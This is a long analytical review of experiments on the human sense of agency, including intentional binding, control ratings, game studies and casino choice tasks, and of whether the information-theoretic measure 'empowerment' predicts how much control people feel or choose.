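With the skin sensor, participants judged their tap to be about 25 ms later when a buzzer followed, and the buzzer to be about 71 ms earlier when a tap had caused it. The total binding was 96 ms, as if the interval between tap and buzzer had shrunk from 250 ms to 154 ms. Binding was 54 ms with the button and 41 ms with the touchpad. These averages come from 21 people, who each spent about 80 minutes on the task.

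The experiment built on 2012 work by David Coyle and colleagues, which introduced binding to research on human-computer interaction. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) summarises the results. Across 19 participants, binding was 43 ms for a key press and 109 ms for a tap on the arm. In a second experiment, people used a mouse to hit targets on a screen while the computer helped by pulling the pointer towards the targets. A little help didn't noticeably reduce the sense of agency, as measured by binding, but a lot of help did, even though the computer had correctly identified the user's target.

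In that second experiment, participants estimated the interval between hitting the target and hearing a beep instead of using the clock. This method is quicker and leaves people free to look at something else, but it doesn't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* suggests that it is also less reliable than the clock. *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding* reports that the amount of binding measured with the clock depends on how fast its hand turns, so figures from two laboratories are hard to compare unless their clocks run at the same speed.

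### What produces the feeling

According to the comparator model, the brain uses a copy of each command it sends to the muscles to predict what the person will see, hear and feel, then compares the prediction with the actual feedback. A match produces a sense of agency and a mismatch weakens it. The model was first developed to explain how people learn and control movements (Kong, 2026, *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*). It fits the effect of noise on the spaceship ratings well, because a noisy ship doesn't go where the keys should have sent it. The effect of the money is harder to explain, because it appeared after the steering was over.

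The cue-integration account allows for both effects. It holds that people infer whether they caused something from several cues, including motor signals, what they see and what they know about the situation, and give more weight to the more reliable ones. Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues (2013), in *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*, describe how this could produce binding. A tap provides information about when the tone occurred, and the tone about when the tap occurred, so the judged time of either event is a weighted average of two cues, t₁ and t₂:

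judged time = w t₁ + (1 − w) t₂, where w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two cues. If σ₁ is half as large as σ₂, the first cue gets 80% of the weight.

The feeling of control appears to depend on both prediction and later inference. In 2008, James Moore and Patrick Haggard varied how often a key press produced a tone. When a tone usually followed, participants judged their key press to be later even on trials without one, which suggests they were predicting it. When tones were less likely, the shift occurred only if a tone sounded, so the tone must have changed the judgement afterwards.

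Evidence about how people weight the cues is more mixed. Giersiepen and colleagues expected the gains and losses to affect ratings more when the steering was noisy, because the participants' own movements were then less informative, but the effect was no larger. They cite an earlier experiment in which outside cues did affect binding more when movements were involuntary. People evidently use several cues, but it isn't clear that they weight them by reliability during a continuous task.

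Neither account explains the feeling by how many different outcomes a person could bring about, which is what empowerment measures. Suppose two buttons play the same tone. Every press produces the tone the person predicted, so the comparator model implies a strong sense of agency. But empowerment is 0, because choosing one button over the other doesn't change the outcome.

### Do the measures agree?

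If binding and ratings both measure the sense of agency, people who show more binding should also report more control. Dewey and Knoblich tested this with 78 people, whose key presses produced a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 ms. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought the interval had lasted, and did the same for intervals between two tones played by the computer. Dewey and Knoblich also measured sensory attenuation, people's tendency to hear a tone as quieter when they caused it.

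The average participant showed clear binding, but binding did not correlate significantly with the ratings (correlations between 0.08 and 0.21) or with sensory attenuation (between 0.13 and 0.25). Dewey and Knoblich point out that it was fairly obvious who had caused the tones, and that ratings might agree better with binding in more ambiguous situations.

Niu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between ratings and estimated intervals. In their experiment, 27 students could earn money by giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, sometimes by choice and sometimes under orders. A pleasant or unpleasant sound followed each decision. With so few people, a correlation must reach about 0.38 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

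In that experiment, participants rated their control at an average of 5.1 out of 7 when they chose freely and 3.8 when they were under orders, and the type of sound made no significant difference. Their time estimates showed no overall effect of orders, so anyone using those alone would have missed the drop in reported control. Under orders, however, participants gave shorter estimates when the sound was pleasant (371 ms) than when it was unpleasant (397 ms).

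Other comparisons also suggest that binding and ratings do not reliably agree. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, found in a pilot study that both measures increased when a virtual hand followed the participant's movements more consistently. The measures diverged when the researchers varied how consistent the hand had been earlier. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) reports no relationship between binding and the Sense of Agency Scale in patients or healthy people. In a virtual-reality experiment, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), binding and ratings were related in only one of six conditions.

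Those are mostly comparisons between people. Someone validating an empowerment score wants to know whether the measures rank *devices* in the same order, and Bergström and colleagues looked at this directly. In their study, 42 people used each of three input devices for three minutes to shoot at passing UFOs in a simple game, then answered three questions about control.

The skin sensor scored higher than the touchpad on all three questions, in line with the binding results. Based on those results, it should also have scored higher than the button, but the button scored higher on one question and there was no significant difference on the other two. Players hit 96% of the targets with the button and 92% with either of the other devices. Across the experiment, people who hit more targets also tended to report more control. The researchers attribute the button's ratings to its better performance,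 which they say hid the difference in the sense of agency. That is plausible but hard to establish with three devices, especially since the researchers never measured binding in the people who played the game.

### Agency or causation?

A more basic objection is that binding may not measure agency at all. The original case for it rested partly on an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the brain made people's fingers twitch. The participants judged the interval between the twitch and the tone to be longer than it was, which suggested that binding requires an intention to act. The rival explanation is that people judge any two events to be closer together in time if they believe one caused the other. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) describes evidence for this, including an experiment in which binding disappeared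 once people believed the two events were unconnected.

*On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that causal inference can explain the magnetic-pulse result too. It also cites recent experiments that found about as much binding without an intended action as with one. In an experiment that Dewey and Knoblich describe, one person started a movement while another was moved along with them. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported a sense of agency.

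Binding does respond to some changes that ought to affect agency. Tapal and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which binding weakened as automation took over more of the task. But automation also makes the operator less of a cause, so the rival explanation, that binding reflects perceived causation, predicts the same result. If that explanation is right, binding could still show whether people notice that an action has an effect, but it would be a poor guide to whether they can choose between effects.

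### Giving instructions to a computer

Binding is even harder to use when a person gives an instruction and a computer does the rest. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) ran two online experiments on this in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. The second included 47 people in its analysis. In some blocks participants chose left or right with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. After the key press, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost moved in that direction to win or lose points.

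Participants underestimated the interval between their key press and the voice by about 42 ms, but not the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement. Being able to choose the direction didn't change either result, but it greatly changed their ratings. Most people said they had caused the movement when they chose the direction with the arrow keys. With the space bar, most said they had not, even when the ghost happened to win points. The ratings therefore reflected a real difference in control that the time estimates did not.

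The absence of binding for the ghost's movement is weaker evidence than it appears, because that interval began with the computer's voice, not the participant's action, and there was no comparison condition in which people just watched. The researchers also adjusted the estimates for the true length of the interval. The adjusted errors average roughly zero over all the trials, so if people underestimate one interval, they will appear to overestimate another. However, the difference between the two intervals was clear, and in the first experiment, which had a similar design, the unadjusted errors followed much the same pattern as the adjusted ones.

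An AI system can take minutes or hours to carry out an instruction, but studies have found binding only over intervals of up to about four seconds. In Haggard's original experiment, binding was strong at 250 ms and had faded by about half a second. Kong's deeper objection is that existing measures concern movements and their effects, while generative AI can influence a person's decision before they move. Someone who clicks to accept a plan written by an AI system fully controls the click but may doubt that the decision was really theirs. Kong proposes measuring agency over decisions separately, though researchers have barely begun to do so. People can still rate their sense of agency when they don't move. In an experiment Kong cites, people reported about as much agency when they believed their thoughts had triggered a sound as when they believed a movement had.

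### What unreliable measures do to a correlation

Suppose a researcher calculates empowerment for a range of situations and compares it with how much control people feel in them. Random errors in either measure will make the relationship look weaker than it is. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add to the variance of each measure but not to the covariance between them, so on average

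observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If the true correlation between empowerment and felt control is 0.6 and the measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.56, or about 0.45. Empowerment would then seem to account for 20% of the variation in felt control, when the true figure is 36%. The study would also need about 37 situations, rather than about 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

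An empowerment score calculated from the known wiring of a device has no random error, so its reliability is 1, and the expected correlation in the example rises to 0.54. For ratings, the relevant reliability is how consistently they distinguish *situations*. The figures for the Sense of Agency Scale don't help here because they describe how well it distinguishes people. Averaging many people's ratings can make up for a noisy question. If one person's rating of a device has a reliability of 0.3, the average of 20 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.9, provided their errors are independent.

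Unreliability might also explain some of the disagreement between binding and ratings. In Dewey and Knoblich's data, binding at 200 ms correlated at 0.72 with binding at 400 ms, and ratings from the two tasks correlated at 0.33. If we treat these as rough estimates of reliability, a true correlation of 0.8 between binding and ratings would show up as 0.39. The highest correlation they observed between the two was 0.21, which would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.43. The true relationship could therefore be moderate, but it is probably not strong enough for binding to stand in for ratings.

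The formula assumes that errors are random, but some errors in ratings are systematic. People report more control when they succeed. If devices with higher empowerment scores are also easier to use, ratings will rise with the score even if people are insensitive to control, and averaging over more raters won't remove the problem. Researchers can try to make people equally successful with every device, as Bergström and colleagues did, though they fell slightly short with the button. They can also set the feedback independently of performance, as in the spaceship experiment, and check how much it changes the ratings.

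## Do people feel more in control when the empowerment score is higher?

They may, but the evidence is weak. In two studies, one with a steering game and one with a jumping game, researchers calculated an empowerment score for each version in advance and then recorded how people fared with it. Neither study asked people how much control they felt. Psychologists have asked that question in experiments that vary how many actions people can choose from, but they did not calculate empowerment. Researchers could easily add the calculation, though the score would depend heavily on what they count as an observation.

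### Steering a car on a phone

In *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) had 12 people steer a car along a randomly moving road on a Nokia phone. The car moved 5 pixels left, stayed where it was or moved 5 pixels right, 33 times a second, depending on whether the player touched the left, middle or right of a control area. The phone beeped whenever the car left the road. After some practice, each person played three versions of the game in random order, for two minutes each.

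The versions differed in two disturbances, noise and delay. Noise pushed the car sideways at random, typically by about 5 pixels a step. Delay made the phone's information about the car ten steps, or 0.3 seconds, out of date. A cloud of points hid the car's exact position, and the cloud was wider in the delayed version because the phone had to predict where the car was.

| Version | Noise (pixels) | Delay (steps) | Empowerment (nats) | Players who liked it most | Players who liked it least |
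|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0 | 1.0986 | 9 | 1 |
| Medium | 5 | 0 | 0.3391 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 5 | 10 | 0.0445 | 0 | 7 |

The highest possible score is log 3, when three actions have three distinct outcomes. Noise as large as the steps lowers the score by making those outcomes harder to tell apart. Delay lowers it further because noise accumulates over ten unseen steps, making a single 5-pixel move hard to detect against an uncertainty of about 17 pixels.

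Players left the road less often in the High version than in the other two, and spent less time off it. The versions also differed significantly in how uncertain people felt about the car's location, how well they thought they had done and how frustrated they were. On average, time off the road and all three ratings followed the order of the empowerment scores. In pairwise comparisons, perceived uncertainty was significantly higher in Low than in the other two versions, but perceived performance differed significantly only between High and Low. People did about equally well in Medium and Low, and rated their performance about the same, even though Medium's empowerment score is more than seven times Low's.

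Trendafilov and Murray-Smith call the relationship between empowerment and these averages "strictly monotonic", but add that results varied too much between people to establish the exact curves.

Almost any sensible measure would have predicted the same order. High has no disturbance, Medium has one and Low has two, so counting disturbances works as well as computing a channel capacity. A harder test would include versions that the formula ranks in an unexpected way, such as one with a fixed delay and no noise. The delay leaves the score at 1.0986 nats, because a player who remembered every press could work out exactly where the car was. Real players can't do this, and Trendafilov and Murray-Smith themselves describe lag as a major obstacle to usability.

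Another problem is that the phone showed a wider cloud in the Low version. When players rated how uncertain they were about the car's location, they may simply have been reporting what they saw on the display. The researchers accept that this rating reflects the design of the system.

The scores also cover only a single step of one-thirtieth of a second, while people steer a car over longer periods. Over a longer period, deliberate moves add up faster than random ones. For one second of steering, the same model gives about 4.2 nats for High, and roughly 1.2 for Medium and 1.1 for Low. Medium and Low should then feel much alike, which fits how people performed. This is mildly encouraging for empowerment, but choosing the period after seeing the results makes it easy to find one that fits.

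Even the players' preferences only partly followed the scores. Four people liked the Medium version least, though its score was in the middle. The researchers point to the picture's erratic, stressful movement as a possible reason. All four were among the five players who kept their effort roughly constant across the versions. Of the other seven players, four cut their effort by nearly 20% when the disturbances appeared and three raised theirs by 20% or more.

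The main problem is that nobody asked the players about control. Frustration and perceived performance are probably related to feeling in control, but both also depend on success, and people did worse in the versions with lower empowerment scores. The study therefore can't distinguish people who felt less control from people who noticed that they kept leaving the road. Follow-up work has not settled this. Trendafilov and Polani (2019), in *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts’ Law*, applied empowerment to simulated arm movements and left validation in user studies to future research.

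### A game that players preferred at a lower score

Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, in *Predicting Player Experience without the Player*, wanted to predict how a computer-generated game level would feel before anyone played it. Their test game has one button. A robot drives to the right at a constant speed, and the player makes it jump over gaps. It can jump only from the floor, so the player has two distinguishable options on the ground, worth 1 bit, and no choice in the air. For each state s in a level, the researchers calculated the empowerment that the player could expect one step later:

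expected empowerment = Σₐ p(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) E(s′)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the player chooses action a, and E(s′) is the one-step empowerment of the next state. Averaged over a level, this is roughly the share of time the player could decide to jump.

The researchers generated levels with averages of 0.65 and 0.85, and practice levels at 0.75. Levels below 0.65 were almost unplayable, and levels above 0.95 had hardly any gaps. Eight people, most of them from university games programmes, played a level of each kind up to five times while thinking aloud. They then said whether the levels felt different and which they enjoyed more.

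The players consistently found the 0.65 levels harder because these had shorter platforms and more gaps, and most had to concentrate more on them. Almost everyone felt more passive in the 0.85 levels, and one player recalled long stretches where they "kind of waited". Most preferred the levels with the lower empowerment score.

Enjoyment and felt control are different things, so this preference doesn't count against empowerment as a measure of felt control. People play games partly for the challenge, and someone can feel completely in control of a level and be bored by it. Nobody rated how in control they felt, and that feeling may well have been stronger in the 0.85 levels. However, the preference is evidence against using empowerment as a general measure of how good an experience is.

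Guckelsberger and colleagues write that empowerment "does not directly correspond to control". They consider it closer to effectance, the experience of getting immediate feedback on one's actions and influencing the game world. One of their players seemed to enjoy this experience, jumping repeatedly on a long platform that had no gaps.

The passivity is harder to reconcile with the score. On a long platform the player can jump at any moment, but jumping makes little difference because the robot lands where it would have been anyway. At the edge of a gap, the same decision determines whether the robot survives. One-step empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. If it were calculated over a horizon longer than a jump, most choices on the platform would lead to the same place, while a choice at the edge would still determine whether the robot survives. That might reverse the ranking of the levels,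 which would bring the score closer to the players' sense of being involved.

In the car study, by contrast, most people preferred the version with the highest empowerment score. In both games, the task was harder when the score was lower. The car's noise was random, so nobody could learn to anticipate it, but the robot's gaps stayed in the same places, and players talked about remembering them for the next attempt.

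### What players call empowering

Players often describe difficulty as part of what made a game empowering. In *I’m the leader and I’m going to save the world*, Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues surveyed 250 people about their video game experiences. They asked 110 people, chosen at random, to describe an experience that had felt empowering, and the other 140 to describe a disempowering one. They deliberately left both words undefined.

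Vornhagen's doctoral thesis, *Challenges in Conducting Theory-Informed Empirical Player Experience Research*, includes the survey and sorts the answers into seven themes, which can overlap. The most common theme among the empowering experiences was "Heroic Victory", with 61 of the 110 accounts. These players had struggled, often for a long time and with little confidence of winning, and then succeeded. "The Joys of Control" covered 37 accounts. Some of these players felt unbeatable, while others enjoyed having many choices in a story or being able to buy any truck they wanted.

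Having many choices is close to what empowerment measures, and some of the disempowering accounts describe a lack of choices. The theme "Out of Their Hands" covers 93 of the 140 disempowering accounts, including one from a player who complained that the choices in a game built around choices didn't really matter. If all the choices led to the same ending, the player's empowerment over the ending was 0.

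Another 36 people felt disempowered because they played badly. Many believed they could succeed in principle, and in multiplayer games they could see others succeeding. A score calculated from the rules of the game would be the same for them as for the people beating them. In accounts of the online battle game League of Legends, some players felt they could do anything and others felt useless. To tell these players apart, a researcher would have to calculate empowerment from what each player can do, given their skill and knowledge of the game.

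The players' ratings also suggest that feeling empowered is linked to skill. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their mastery at 6.1 on average in the empowering experiences and 3.9 in the disempowering ones. Their ratings of how easy the game was to control differed much less, at 5.8 and 5.0.

None of this tests empowerment in the technical sense, because nobody calculated an empowerment score for any of the games. People were also recalling memorable episodes, sometimes from years earlier, and they tend to associate the everyday word "empowering" with triumph. Still, the survey suggests that researchers who want to measure felt control should ask about control, because a question about how empowered people feel would partly measure whether they had won.

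### Seven keys and one tone

Laboratory tasks can remove winning and losing. Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, had people press a key and hear a tone 200 milliseconds later. Depending on the block, participants had to use one particular key, could choose among three, or could choose among seven. Every key produced the same tone. The researchers measured intentional binding with the clock method.

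Choosing a different key never changed the sound, so empowerment over the tone was 0 bits whether participants had one key, three or seven. They could also control when the tone came by choosing when to press, but they could do that equally well in every block. Binding still rose with the number of keys, whereas it should have stayed the same if it tracked empowerment. The average timing errors of the 23 people in the analysis imply binding of about 12 ms with one key, 30 ms with three and 67 ms with seven.

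This result counts against empowerment if the agent observes only the tone. But people can also see and feel which key they are pressing. If that counts as an observation, each key has a distinguishable outcome, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys, which is 0, 1.58 and 2.81 bits for one, three and seven keys. Binding then rises with the score, and the same data support empowerment.

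The definition of empowerment allows the observation to include the user's own key press or only what the device does. There is a precedent for including the body, because the agent in the original research's grid worlds senses its own position. But if the key press counts, an unplugged keyboard with 100 keys has an empowerment of 6.6 bits, because its user can still tell the keys apart. A designer who wants to measure control over the device would surely want that score to be 0. If the observation includes only what the device does, Barlas and Obhi's result is evidence that the sense of agency can change while empowerment stays the same.

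This evidence is not strong. For overall binding, only the difference between one key and seven was statistically significant, and only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold. Part of the difference also comes from the baseline trials, in which no tone followed the key press. When a tone followed, people judged their key press to be 11 to 13 ms too early regardless of the number of keys. In the baseline trials, the error was 36 ms with one key and 58 ms with seven. Subtracting the baseline therefore produces about 22 of the 55 ms separating one key from seven, although Barlas and Obhi argue that the subtraction removes any influence of the extra mental effort of choosing.

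They also didn't ask participants how much control they felt, so the experiment is only as informative as binding is about agency.

### When the arrow matches the key

A later experiment, reported in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018), did include ratings. It gave 22 people four keys marked left, right, up and down. On each trial, the screen showed which keys they could use, from one to all four. After the key press, an arrow appeared with the same beep every time. The arrow matched the key half the time and otherwise pointed in one of the other three directions. People estimated the interval between the key press and the arrow in one part of the experiment, and rated their control over the arrow from 1 to 6 in another.

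People had a little influence over the arrow whenever they had a choice, because it was more likely to match the key they pressed than to point in any other particular direction. The table shows the resulting empowerment and the average responses. A shorter estimate means stronger binding.

| Keys available | Empowerment over the arrow (bits) | Empowerment if the key press also counts (bits) | Control rating (1 to 6) | Estimated interval (ms) |
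|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.32 | 432 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1 | 3.50 | 419 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 413 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2 | 3.87 | 407 |

This is the most direct evidence that felt control rises with empowerment. The choice of sensor doesn't affect the ranking here. The ratings rose by about half a point in total, a modest but statistically significant trend.

The number of keys had a much smaller effect than whether the arrow happened to match. People rated their control at 4.40 on average when it matched and 2.80 when it didn't. They reported more control with only one permitted key and a matching arrow (4.16) than with a free choice of four keys and an arrow that didn't match (3.02), even though one key gave them no empowerment over the arrow and four gave them as much as the experiment allowed.

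One can fairly defend empowerment by pointing out that the score describes a situation, while a match on one trial is luck. Devices that match more often will usually have higher scores too. If the arrow matched every time, a person with four keys would have 2 bits of empowerment over it instead of 0.21. This doesn't explain the single-key case, because an arrow that always matches the only permitted key gives the person 0 bits, and these ratings suggest that people would still report a fair amount of control over it.

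The number of keys may also matter apart from its effect on outcomes, because participants chose which key to press when they had several but followed an instruction when they had one. Both papers suggest that choosing an action oneself strengthens the sense of agency. That would explain why binding rose in the earlier experiment, where the choice had no effect on the tone. Neither experiment compared seven keys that share one tone with seven keys that each have their own, which would have separated the effect of choosing from the effect of influencing the tone.

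Binding and ratings also agreed less well than the table suggests. Barlas and Kopp measured binding at delays of 100, 300 and 500 ms between key and arrow, and collected ratings only at 100 ms. At that delay, the ratings rose with the number of keys, but binding did not change significantly.

### A different use of mutual information

Noise, delay and poor feedback can also lower empowerment while the number of actions stays the same. In *The Role of Temporal Contingency and Integrity of Visual Inputs*, Mizuhara and Uhlhaas (2021) varied how much a cursor lagged and how much of the time it was invisible, to see how each affected the sense of agency. They analysed the results with mutual information. The 40 participants used a touchpad to follow a dot along a wavy line. On half the trials they moved the cursor themselves, and on the other half the computer replayed one of their earlier movements.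 After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they were that they had moved the cursor.

When people really were moving the cursor, their confidence fell as the lag increased and as the cursor disappeared for longer. We would expect this if the sense of agency followed empowerment, because both disturbances make it harder to tell from the screen what one's finger has done. The lag also varied from moment to moment, so people could not have corrected for it just by remembering their movements. But the researchers didn't calculate empowerment, and asking people who moved the cursor is not quite the same as asking how much control they had.

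Instead, they calculated the mutual information between the ratings and the level of lag or invisibility (three settings each). This measures how much one can learn about the disturbance from a participant's rating. Unlike empowerment, it leaves out the participants' actions and involves no maximisation.

The average was 0.45 bits when participants moved the cursor and 0.34 bits when they watched a replay. They could not affect the cursor during a replay, so their empowerment over it was 0. Their ratings still carried information about the disturbances, because people became less inclined to believe they were moving the cursor when it lagged or kept vanishing. Some of the 0.34 bits is probably also a statistical artefact, because random variation alone can produce an estimate of about 0.1 bits with nine possible ratings, three settings and 108 trials of each kind per person.

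## Do people choose situations with higher empowerment?

People often choose situations with higher empowerment, at least when they can tell what each situation would let them do. Psychologists have offered people a choice between rooms in an imaginary casino, and have analysed millions of moves in an online game about creating new things. Choices have an advantage over ratings because people don't have to interpret a question about control. But people may choose a situation for reasons other than liking control, such as expecting to earn more there.

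### Slot machines and bits

The casino experiments measure control by instrumental divergence (ID), the measure of how much the outcome distributions of the available actions differ. Its formula compares the distributions of two actions, P₁ and P₂, with their average, P*. Each logarithm of a ratio in the formula splits into a difference between two logarithms, and the terms then add up to the entropy of the average minus the average of the two entropies:

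ID = H(P*) − [½ H(P₁) + ½ H(P₂)]

Instrumental divergence is the mutual information between action and outcome for a person who uses both actions equally often. One-step empowerment is the mutual information under the mix of actions that maximizes it, which may not be an equal mix, so instrumental divergence can be lower than empowerment but not higher. With two actions, it is at most about 6% lower. With many actions, it can be much lower, as in the earlier example of 100 actions of which 99 lead to the same state.

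In the first casino experiments, each slot machine gave one of three coloured tokens. Some machines had probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for the three colours, and the others had 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The average of the two distributions is 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, which has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the divergence between them is 0.7 bits.

In 70% of plays, the token's colour reveals which machine the player used. In the other 30%, the player gets the colour that both machines produce equally often. If a player uses one machine for a share q of the plays, the mutual information between machine and colour is 0.7 times the entropy of that choice. This entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when q is one half, so the empowerment is 0.7 bits, the same as the divergence. Two identical machines have a divergence and an empowerment of 0.

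### Choosing a room

In 2016, Mistry and Liljeholm gave 24 students four of these machines, two of each type. The students practised until they could state every probability to within 0.2. In each of 36 rounds, they chose between two rooms with two machines each, then played six times in the room they chose. Some rooms had two different machines and others had two identical ones.

In 12 of the rounds that offered both kinds of room, all the machines had the same average payout and their tokens were equally unpredictable. The students still chose the room with different machines significantly more often than chance, and their average preference was about one standard deviation from indifference (d = 1.02). The money was imaginary, but the students responded to differences in payouts in other rounds.

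The participants may simply have liked variety, since a room with different machines can produce three colours and a room with identical machines only two. A second experiment, with 24 students, tested this by having a computer alternate between the two machines in some rooms. The tokens in these rooms are as varied as before, but the student's empowerment over them is 0.

Students chose the room with different machines more often when they would play there themselves than when the computer would. When the computer would play in that room and the student would play in the room with identical machines, the choices were at chance level. People who choose by empowerment would show this pattern, because empowerment is 0 in both rooms. But so would people who like both variety and playing, if the two preferences cancelled out. Students also preferred playing to watching more strongly when the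 machines within each room differed than when they were identical. This is better evidence against the explanation that two separate preferences cancelled out, because if they had only added together, students would have preferred playing equally strongly in both cases.

Norton and Liljeholm, in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, repeated the task with real money, and analysed brain scans of 26 people as they chose. They compared two ways of predicting the choices. One used only the expected money, and the other added a bonus for divergence:

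value of a room = expected money + w × ID

The researchers estimated w separately for each person. When at least one room offered control, the model with the bonus fitted the choices better than the model with only money (18.7 against 22.3, where lower is better). When neither room offered control, the model with only money fitted slightly better. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that responds to the value of food, money and clothes, also followed the difference between the rooms more closely when the researchers included the bonus.

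### Control or prudence?

None of this shows that people value control for its own sake. In both studies the value of the tokens changed every few rounds, always just after players had committed to a room. A player who cared only about money would have had good reason to choose a room with different machines.

In the 2016 study, all the machines sometimes had the same average payout. At other times, one type paid an average of $2.30 a play and the other $1.60. A room with one machine of each type then always contains a better machine, while a room with two identical machines might contain two good ones or two bad ones. If the payouts change and each type is equally likely to become the better one, a player can average $2.30 a play in the first room but only $1.95 in the second. The ability to switch is therefore worth 35 cents a play. It is worth nothing if the computer alternates between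 the machines, so prudence also predicts the results of the second experiment.

Mistry and Liljeholm suggested that some students gave up money for control, since they sometimes chose a room worth $1.95 a play over one worth $2.30. But $1.95 is the average payout of the two machines in the first room. A student who always used the better machine would have expected $2.30 in either room, so would have given up nothing.

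Norton and Liljeholm partly addressed this problem with a third model, which assumed that players would use the better machine about as often as they actually did. It fitted less well than the model with the bonus (21.1 against 18.7). However, all three models calculated payouts from the previous round's token values, and none allowed for prudent players also considering what the tokens might be worth next. The brain scans don't help identify why players valued a room, because a region that responds to value should respond to a more valuable room whatever makes it valuable.

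*Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization* (Liljeholm, 2022) compared the two explanations directly. In each of 48 rounds, 120 people saw pie charts of the machines' probabilities and chose a room. They learned how much each colour would win or lose them only after choosing. Control was weaker than in the earlier studies, with divergences between 0 and 0.20 nats (0.29 bits). People chose the room with the higher divergence 58% of the time when they would play themselves in either room and 54% of the time when the computer would play, so only four percentage points of the preference depended on having control.

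One of Liljeholm's models treated divergence as a reward in itself, with a bonus like the one in the imaging study. Another planned ahead by averaging what the better machine would pay under each of many possible token values. The planning model fitted people's choices best, and simulated gamblers that used it earned the most.

Its advantage over the bonus model is less impressive than the reported effect size (d = 2.07) suggests. The measure of fit penalizes the bonus model by about 2.4 points for every participant because that model has one more adjustable parameter. A fixed penalty can make even a small advantage look very consistent across participants.

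The two explanations also differ in which increases in divergence should matter most. People responded more to a small increase when both rooms had little divergence than when both had more. Liljeholm interprets this as people valuing the first small difference because it lets them avoid a colour that might turn out to be costly. But planning would produce the same pattern without any special concern about losses. Suppose two machines have mirror-image odds of producing red or blue, and each colour is equally likely to be worth any whole number of dollars from −3 to 3. At a divergence of 0.04 nats, being able to choose between the machines is worth about 32 cents a play. Increasing the divergence from 0.15 to 0.20 nats adds only 9 cents.

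People also avoided rooms with identical machines when the computer was going to play, which neither model predicts. Whatever caused this may have contributed to the pattern. Planning is still the more plausible explanation, since the task rewarded planning and the explanation requires no special taste for control. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledged that the preference might shrink or disappear if the token values never changed. A version of the task with fixed values, announced in advance, would test that.

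If people plan in this way, their choices support the idea behind empowerment better than they support the formula. Being able to get whichever outcome one turns out to want is a large part of effective control, and the players evidently noticed which rooms offered it. But the benefit to a planner isn't proportional to the number of bits, and may not even increase with it. On both of the devices described earlier, pressing the button raises the chance of the light by 50 percentage points, from 25% on the first and from 0% on the second. The planner doesn't yet know what the light or its absence will be worth. With the same range of possible values as before, being able to decide whether to press is worth 57 cents a play on both devices, because pressing changes the chance of the light by the same amount. A planner would therefore have no preference between them, but someone choosing by empowerment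 would take the second because its empowerment is higher.

### Inventing things in Little Alchemy 2

The casino rooms offered at most two machines, whereas the online game *Little Alchemy 2* has 259,560 possible combinations of elements. Players begin with four elements (water, fire, earth and air) and combine them two at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example, which the player can then use in later combinations. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the combinations produce anything. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed the moves of 29,493 people, who tried nearly 4.7 million combinations over three weeks.

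Brändle and colleagues define the empowerment of an element as the number of different elements it can produce when combined with others. "Human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to only one, a UFO. Players can't be sure what a combination will make, so the value of trying one depends on their expectations. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, who reused the data, write the value as

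E(A + B) = P(success) × Σ P(result is i) × E(i)

Someone who thinks that combining clay and life has a 60% chance of making a human, and will otherwise make nothing, would value the attempt at about 50. Brändle and colleagues couldn't ask about every combination, so they used neural networks to approximate players' intuitions. The networks learned from the meanings of the elements' names and from parts of the game's rules.

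Despite its name, this measure differs from channel capacity in several ways. Capacity covers everything a player could bring about from their present position, whereas the game measure scores one element at a time and includes combinations with elements the player hasn't found yet. It also leaves out the logarithm, though that alone wouldn't change which of two elements ranks higher, since 83 outcomes would be 6.4 bits and a single outcome 0 bits.

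The two measures can move in opposite directions. Players never lose an element, so the nine people who found all 720 could no longer change their collections. If the observation is the collection, their empowerment was then 0. The study can therefore show whether people seek elements with many uses, but not whether they seek states with a high channel capacity.

The researchers compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. Players tended to choose combinations with higher empowerment values (a coefficient of 0.38). They also tended to choose elements they had used less often, as someone trying to reduce their uncertainty about the game would, but this effect was smaller (0.22). Recency had a much larger coefficient (1.76) because players often reused an element they had just tried, which the game's layout encourages by leaving an element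 in the play area after a failed attempt. Adding recency to the analysis didn't weaken the effect of empowerment.

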